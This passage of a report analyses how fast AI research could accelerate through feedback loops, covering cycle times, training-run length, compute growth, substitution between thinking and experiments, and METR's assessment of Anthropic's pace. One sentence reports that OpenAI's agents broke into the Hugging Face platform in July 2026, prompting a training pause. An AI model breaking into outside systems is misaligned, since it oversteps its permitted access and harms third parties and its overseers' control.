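| Hardening rate h (per year) | Cycle time of six months | Cycle time of a tenth of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Limit at very high effort | 0.85 | 0.17 |

With six-month cycles, the first tenfold increase in effort more than halves the doubling time, but the next shortens it by less than two months. The growth rate approaches ln R / τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the cycle length. At this limit, the lead multiplies by R in each cycle, and more effort can't speed up amplification, though a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number still could. Burtsev adds that other obstacles, such as the difficulty of coordinating many parallel projects, may stop a laboratory before it reaches this limit.

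Whether cycle time is the main constraint depends on the hardening rate, h, which nobody has measured. When h is 1, a tenfold increase in effort helps more than a cycle one fifth as long. When h is 10, the shorter cycle cuts the doubling time by two thirds, while another tenfold increase in effort cuts it by less than a sixth.

Shorter cycles also cannot turn a fading loop into an amplifying one, because the reproduction number does not depend on the cycle length τ. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of 0.56 for this number, at which an initial gain of 1 eventually grows to about 2.3. If each round takes one cycle, the first four rounds bring 90% of the additional gain. Shortening the cycle from six months to three cuts the time for these rounds from two years to one, but does not change the total gain.

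Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the development cycles add up to a finite total, as in Chalmers's example, where each generation takes half as long as the last. Cycles can keep getting shorter and still shrink too slowly for this. If they took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first thousand would take about seven and a half years, and the total would keep growing without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If every cycle took at least a month, no more than 12 rounds of improvement could build on one another in a year.

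### From 72 years to less than half a year

Burtsev's simulations show much larger time savings. On their capability scale from 0 to 1, he labels 0.5 as artificial general intelligence and 0.8 as superintelligence, and calls both thresholds illustrative. Without feedback, a laboratory needs 72 years to get from the first threshold to the second. This falls to 53 years with weak feedback, then to 12, 2.7 and 0.45 years as the feedback gets stronger.

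The cycle time is half a year in every scenario, so shorter cycles do not contribute to the speed. In the strongest scenario, the laboratory passes from the first threshold to the second in less than one cycle, so the AI that crosses the first threshold has no time to improve the research before the second crossing. All the feedback in that interval comes from earlier, weaker systems whose contributions were already in the cycle.

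Burtsev chose these strengths of feedback for illustration. The strongest scenario starts with a reproduction number of 3.75 and peaks at about 5.3, more than nine times the rough estimate of 0.56. The 72-year interval also results largely from his assumptions. He set the first threshold at 2050, close to the median in a survey of experts, and his assumption about how research gets harder makes the time between the first and second thresholds three times the time between today and the first. If he had placed superintelligence at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the interval without feedback would be 32 years. The simulations show clearly that feedback can shorten a late stage of progress far more than an early one, but they give no reason to expect any particular interval.

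### Which parts of a cycle AI shortens

In a typical cycle, researchers test ideas in experiments, build the successful ones into a large training run, evaluate the resulting model and start using it in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and the agents later did notably more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. The output figures measure how much text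 the agents produced, not how much time they saved. But they suggest that AI is shortening the time researchers spend preparing and fixing experiments more than the time they spend choosing what to try.

Agents that monitor a training run can catch failures earlier, but the chips still need time to do the calculations. Evaluation may take longer as models improve. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training.

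A hypothetical 26-week cycle might have two weeks for ideas, eight for experiments, twelve for training, three for evaluation and one for moving staff to the new model. If agents make the experiments four times as fast, the cycle shortens by 23%, to 20 weeks. Training then takes up 60% of the shorter cycle.

Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model can help researchers without a new training run. A laboratory therefore has several feedback loops of different lengths, and a single figure for its cycle time is an average over them.

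### How long a training run is worth

A longer run on the same chips uses more computing power, but a laboratory that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best balance for a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If the computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g_H, a run of length L that ends at the deadline delivers an amount proportional to e^(−g_H · L) · L. The amount is greatest when L = 1 / g_H. If algorithms also improve at a rate g_S, and the developer has to settle on them at the start, the formula becomes:

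L = 1 / (g_H + g_S)

Epoch AI later updated the inputs. If chips become 1.35 times as cost-effective and algorithms three times as efficient each year, L is 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. At those rates, waiting one month makes the rest of the run about 12% more productive. A developer planning a 12-month run would lose 8% of its training time by waiting, so it should start later. A developer planning a six-month run would lose 17%, so it should start at once.

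The longest training run that makes economic sense depends on how the developer pays for its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small part of a large data centre would do better to wait and train briefly on many more chips. In May 2026 they added the case of a developer that keeps buying newer chips during a run but cannot change its algorithms. With their older growth rates, the limit for that developer is 10.2 months.

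Feedback would lower the limit. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. Developers would shorten part of the cycle because progress had already sped up, to avoid committing to methods that would soon be out of date.

Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have actually lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and its central estimate is that they will reach the economic limit in May 2027. Longer runs supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. Faster progress over those years evidently did not require shorter training runs.

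### Does retraining block rapid acceleration?

If every new generation of AI models has to train from scratch for months, retraining might slow a feedback loop that could otherwise speed up quickly. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examines this possibility for a laboratory that has fully automated its research and whose software progress would accelerate if retraining took no time. Its central estimate is that software in such a laboratory has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

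Retraining raises the number of doublings needed from five to six. The laboratory uses five doublings to train more capable models, which double the pace of research. It uses the sixth to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, which halves the training time if the same chips do the work. The whole cycle then takes half as long. Acceleration is only about 20% slower in this analysis, though in an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

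A simple simulation gives a much longer delay. Forethought assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every month at first, roughly ten times today's pace, and measures the time until simulated capability becomes infinite. With one set of parameters, this takes 5 months without retraining, 10 months with initial training runs of 30 days and 16 months with initial runs of 100 days. The delays are longer than in the first analysis because the simulated laboratory automates its research suddenly, while its training runs are still long. In the first analysis, the laboratory shortens its runs gradually as research speeds up.

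This answers the claim that retraining makes acceleration impossible fairly well, but it is weaker on how long retraining would delay acceleration. The simulation adds new training to an existing model, which is less demanding than training one from scratch. The argument for six doublings also depends on a laboratory spreading its training efficiently over its chips, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if the laboratory can't do this. The analysis also gives no reason to expect self-sustaining acceleration from a loop that starts below the threshold for it.

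### What release dates can tell us

New models are the most visible sign of faster development. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. These figures measure how long each model led, not how long it took to develop, so they don't show that development cycles have shrunk from a year to seven weeks.

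But seven developers that each release a model every 49 weeks, evenly spaced, can produce a new leader every seven weeks. With the same cycles, if one developer is far enough ahead of the others, its model leads for 49 weeks, until its own successor arrives. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* similarly treats the chart as a sign of how long rivals took to match GPT-4 and of fiercer competition since.

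A developer can also replace its own leading model. OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn between April and October 2025, so three of the changes in the lead were from one OpenAI model to another.

The steps between leaders have been small too. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, it rises by less than 2 points in seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, although the uncertainty range for GPT-5's score, for example, is 147 to 156. It says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

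Looking at one developer removes the effect of rivals taking turns in the lead. The table lists each Anthropic model, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that outscored all its predecessors in Epoch AI's data. The intervals and gains follow from the release dates and scores. Epoch AI occasionally recalculates the index, so a gain can differ by about a point between editions.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model | ECI score | Gain in points |
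|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | – | 141.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 146.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | 149.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 | 0.8 |
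| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 161.0 | 2.7 |

The first four intervals average 68 days and the last four average 49. The average gain per release also rose, from 1.9 points to 2.8, so Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, from about 10 to about 21 points a year. The larger gains contributed slightly more to this than the shorter intervals did. With so few releases, a single one can strongly affect the average, and Opus 4.6 alone accounts for about half of the later gain.

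The change in the intervals is even more fragile. Without Claude Fable 5, the later intervals average 62 days, not much less than the earlier average of 68. Fable 5 came twelve days after Opus 4.8, far too soon for Anthropic to have developed it with the help of Opus 4.8 from the beginning, so the two models must have been in development at the same time. Overlapping projects can make releases more frequent without shortening any development cycle. Two teams that each need 26 weeks can together release a model every 13 weeks, but an improvement by either team still takes 26 weeks to give researchers better tools.

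One set of advances can also lead to several releases. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained them with methods similar to those it used for Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to its list of releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

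Fable 5.2 arrived 153 days after Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 in between, so the versions came about eleven weeks apart on average. That is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's record-setting models in 2025, although the company was also releasing new Opus models during those months. Measuring the cycle time in Burtsev's equation requires the date researchers began using a model and the date they began using a successor that benefited from that work. Public release can come well after either date.

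## What computing power adds to the loop, and where it limits it

In research, a laboratory uses computing power, or compute, for three main purposes. It trains the models it releases, runs experiments to test ideas before those final training runs, and runs the AI systems that write code and plan experiments for its staff. The experiments include failed runs and models that never reach the public. All three uses compete for the same chips.

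Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate, along with similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A laboratory with this split could double the size of its final runs by giving up one ninth of its experiments. OpenAI did not, presumably because its managers valued the experiments more.

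Running AI researchers has since become a larger use of computing power. OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs coding tools grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it can't have started above 1%. This is a very fast change in how OpenAI works, but the current share is not public, so the figure doesn't show how much of its research compute now runs AI researchers.

### How fast compute is growing

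Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The total was then more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that compares each chip with Nvidia's H100 processor, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Sales of new chips are growing more slowly. In October Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year if additions grow only 2.5-fold. After a year of 3.3-fold growth, the total would grow 2.7-fold the next year and 2.6-fold the year after, even if nobody retired a chip. Growth in additions may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia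 had not booked any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by July, so any further slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Without longer runs, growth would have been about 3.6-fold a year. Once it is no longer economical to lengthen runs, developers will need even more chips to keep up the old pace. METR found that compute growth did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but slower compute growth could still hold back later progress.

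### How many copies the same chips can run

When a training run ends, the laboratory can use the same chips to run the finished model. Suppose the run took 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. That is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, while the other numbers in this calculation are assumptions. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips performed about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If the model needs 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word) and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, then each copy needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second:

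5.8 × 10^19 / (2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 million copies

Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, because they have to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the same hardware could run about 290,000 copies. The number of copies therefore depends on memory speed as well as calculation speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the total memory bandwidth of AI chips at 4.1-fold a year, so the number of copies could grow faster than the figures for computing capacity imply.

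Even 290,000 copies would outnumber the research staff of any laboratory, but each copy is a stream of text, not the equivalent of a researcher. Generating text faster doesn't give the model an ability it lacks, and copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, as Salvaggio and Lambert argue.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of each unit of compute, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of work on some cannot fully make up for a shortage on others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, a plentiful input can replace a scarce one well enough for output to keep growing, but when it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits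 output.

The table applies this structure with an assumed elasticity of 0.5. It gives research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce without AI, if people move to the tasks that AI can't do.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the staff's labour | Output if people must do 20% of tasks | Output if people must do 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 21 | 50 |
| 800 | 24.5 | 91 |
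| Unlimited | 25 | 100 |

When people must do a fifth of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 80 to 800 times the staff's labour raises output by less than 20%. If AI labour stays at 80 times the staff's but people must do only a tenth of the tasks, output more than doubles. A more capable model can therefore be worth more than any number of extra copies of a weaker one. These calculations leave out limits on compute for experiments and training, so the limit on a real laboratory's output could be lower.

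An experiment by METR gives some evidence that extra AI labour has diminishing returns. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The result for the agents comes from a single run on one task, but it directly compares buying more AI work with buying more human work.

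Laboratories can also run more copies of a model on the same chips by finding more efficient ways to run it. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an additional feedback loop. The earlier example of a fading loop had a reproduction number of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Suppose that research on running models has the same elasticities, and that 1% more AI labour speeds up both kinds of research by 0.25%. The additional loop contributes 0.25 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.35) = 0.48, which raises the total to 1.14, so gains amplify instead of fading. The NanoGPT result suggests that the assumed 0.25% would fall quickly as spending rises. If it fell to zero, only the core loop would remain.

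### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers still have to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited compute for experiments as one of the frictions that could slow a software feedback loop. But better thinking might reduce the need for experiments, because a good researcher discards weak ideas early and designs small tests that answer the question.

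Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement as a question about the elasticity of substitution, σ. They combine research compute K and thinking labour L, human or AI, into research effort F:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so effort is also 1. If labour rises to 100 and compute stays at 1, effort rises to about 30 when σ is 2, but only to 1.98 when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5 and compute still at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise effort above 2.

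If σ is below 1 and compute is constant, an intelligence explosion requires each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a fixed human workforce could already produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the requirement is much weaker. The direct elasticity of algorithmic improvement to efficiency and the elasticity of improvement to research effort must add up to more than 1. With values of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, the loop would explode if σ were above 1 and fade if below.

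A value below 1 implies a ceiling but does not determine how high it is. In the same example with γ at 0.1, unlimited labour could raise research effort tenfold before the shortage of compute prevented further gains, so a laboratory could still speed up a great deal.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They tested whether firms shifted strongly towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages, as they should if compute can easily replace labour. The simplest version of the test gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

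An alternative version counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute. If each operation becomes 30% cheaper while the largest runs become five times as big, a full-scale experiment costs 3.5 times as much. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is negative and so not allowed by the model, but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

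The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always one third of training compute. The Epoch AI estimate for the same year implies that experiments took nine times as much compute as final runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio varied. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the calculation for large experiments, so the resulting estimate in effect depends on how staff numbers moved with relative prices.

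The simplest version's estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, although by only about one standard error. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. A laboratory could run the survey in a week, and outsiders would learn more from it than from further analysis of these 27 observations.

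AI could also loosen the constraint by making small experiments more informative. Researchers who can predict a full-scale result from a run a thousandth of the size can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu assume in their estimates that this ability does not improve.

### Whether better algorithms need larger runs

Small experiments are a good guide only if the improvements that work at small scale are also the ones that matter at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and found that the improvements' combined gain was less than tenfold.

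A further comparison covered models of different sizes. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one step at a time, while the transformer, which underlies today's language models, processes many words at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data, and a 2.6-fold gain to the remaining improvements. Together these multiply to about 3,400-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

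The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 scale is long, and a small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably. The reconstruction also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the figure of 352.

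The reproduction number is calibrated on the past growth of algorithmic efficiency, so if growing compute produced part of that growth, the estimate overstates the contribution of research. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year for small models. For a laboratory that could train only such models, the reproduction number would be 0.21 instead of the earlier 0.56.

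The choice of comparison can also create the appearance of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, with no new algorithms. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how strict the limit could be. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T. Their extreme alternative is:

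C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A rises from 5 to 10, capability rises from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. In this case, capability could not exceed T², however much automated researchers improved the algorithms.

The evidence does not require anything this extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect something milder. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because growing compute made those algorithms worth finding. If compute stopped growing, laboratories could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. The historical data cannot show how well this would work, because the leading laboratories have never had to do it for long.

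### Revenue that buys more compute

Compute can grow as AI improves, because revenue from better AI can pay for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition then covers three channels, whose strengths must add up to more than 1.

To see how they combine, take the fading loop with a reproduction number of 0.67 and let r be the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, 1% more data raises it by 0.1%, and 1% more compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.4%. The channels are then:

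- **Better algorithms**, which contribute 0.67 without any extra money.
- **Revenue spent on training compute and data**, which contributes r × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6r.
- **Revenue spent on compute for research**, which contributes r × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.33r.

The total exceeds 1 when r is above about 0.36. If r is 0.3, the total is 0.95 and gains fade, while if r is 0.5, it is 1.13 and gains grow. The calculation assumes that 1% more revenue lets a laboratory add chips and data 1% faster. Part of this loop would continue even if algorithmic research stopped completely, because spending on training can raise capability without better algorithms.

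Nobody has a good estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies typically grows around threefold a year, but most of the money these companies spend comes from investors, not customers. The loop can therefore move faster than revenue alone would allow while investors expect large profits, but it can stall if they lose confidence, even if the models keep improving. The response in the wider economy looks weak so far. Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

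*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. A discovery in one sector can make research in another more productive, as better chips do for software. Suppose a 1% advance in software speeds up further software progress by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, while a 1% advance in chips speeds up further chip progress by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Alone, each sector would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. If both advance by 1%, each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they can sustain acceleration.

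Davidson and colleagues also include the loop from output to research spending. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as task automation advances fast enough. Much of the argument depends on this condition, because critics such as Lambert use "bottleneck" to mean tasks that stay difficult to automate.

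Forethought gives the software loop about even odds of sustaining acceleration by itself. Its rough odds for hardware are higher, at 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production may rank highest partly because a factory can make more chips of a known design without any new discovery. But factories take years to build, so a hardware loop could take longer to have an effect even if it is more likely to sustain acceleration.

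### When construction holds software back

Burtsev examines what happens when software improves faster than anyone can build data centres. In his example, a system at the superintelligence threshold takes 100 times as much compute to run as one at the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. With moderately strong feedback, software takes about 12 years to get from the AGI threshold to the superintelligence threshold.

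If the world has eight times the compute it needs when software reaches the first threshold, capacity grows fast enough that construction causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, capacity has to grow another 50-fold, which takes about 15.6 years, so the system arrives nearly four years later than software alone would have allowed. If it has three quarters of what it needs, the shortage also delays the first threshold, by about 14 months.

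Compute is now growing much faster than in this example. At 2.5-fold a year, 50-fold growth takes only 4.3 years, and the four-year delay disappears. But in his strongest scenario, software passes from the first threshold to the second in less than half a year. Even with eight times the necessary compute at the start, the world would need 2.8 years at today's growth rate to build enough for the second threshold. Faster research would then lengthen the lag between what software could do and what anyone could run.

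Current data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. If both trends describe similar sites, developers get about 1.4 times as much computing from each unit of power as they did a year earlier, and the rest of the growth requires more electricity.

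Chips limit some developers more than others. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Money may become a limit later. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside funding. Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, up from 0.7%. If chips become 1.35 times as cost-effective each year, growing capacity 2.5-fold a year requires spending to rise about 1.85-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from 1.4% of GDP to about 9% in three years if GDP barely grew. Investors would probably want to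 see far more revenue before paying for that, although Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Local opposition can stop projects that already have funding. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, developers abandoned projects worth $85 billion. A company can often build elsewhere, but it then has to find another site and get a new power connection and new permits, and faster algorithms do little to speed up those steps.

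## Measurements of faster AI development inside the laboratories

The estimates so far rely mostly on public data, which leave out unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its researchers. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct measurement to date of how much AI speeds up AI research.

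METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. They included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

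Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

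METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that almost every version came out near two. METR also made a judgement based on all the evidence, including the confidential part. It thinks the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

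METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the causes add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 added to the old pace, and Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI's contribution is more uncertain than the total. AI has added about 15% to the old pace if the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, but 160% if the acceleration is 3 times and AI accounts for 80%.

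Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is confidential, but Rodriguez describes the part METR could share. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it has lasted. Several researchers said AI had sped up their area a lot, and one had seen promising directions emerge because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude". The acceleration also began around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. This timing is weak support, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

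### How well the doubling holds up

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the exact causes of the faster development would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to speed up.

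The benchmark scores are therefore the best-known part of the case but not the main part. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Rodriguez cites, points out that METR reached its conclusion mainly from other evidence, and METR says the confidential material made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers have to trust METR about that material. It helps that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data for it and commented on the analysis.

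The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds a pace only 1.4 times the old one. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year and has just gained 19, of which 5 came from a single unusually large run. The underlying pace is then 14 points a year. Such a jump can occur even if compute did not grow faster on average, because a laboratory may concentrate its compute growth in one big run.

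Claude Mythos Preview was an unusual model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI forecasting, argues that help from AI was probably not enough to explain the jump. The three internal models that METR examined are newer, so the steeper trend no longer depends on Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae.

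A slow starting period would also make the later pace look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Rodriguez describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up.

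Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with the idea that Anthropic was catching up. The pace of Anthropic's record-setting releases roughly doubled, from about 10 points a year to about 21, while the frontier, meaning the best score from any developer, rose steadily at about 14. Anthropic's recent pace is therefore only 1.5 times that of the frontier. However, a company that leads has no one left to catch up with. If Anthropic keeps its recent pace as the leader and releases its best models, the frontier on Epoch AI's index will have to rise faster than 14 points a year. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it with public data, but the test convinced him.

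Another dispute is whether the acceleration came from AI or from faster growth in inputs. According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but laboratories can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. Greater spending on agents is both an increase in inputs and the means by which AI speeds up research, so some of the disagreement may be about how to classify the same expense.

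Because AECI consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, it may overstate progress on other work. It may also understate some progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody has done a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence of a doubling across the industry.

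### Anthropic's own threshold

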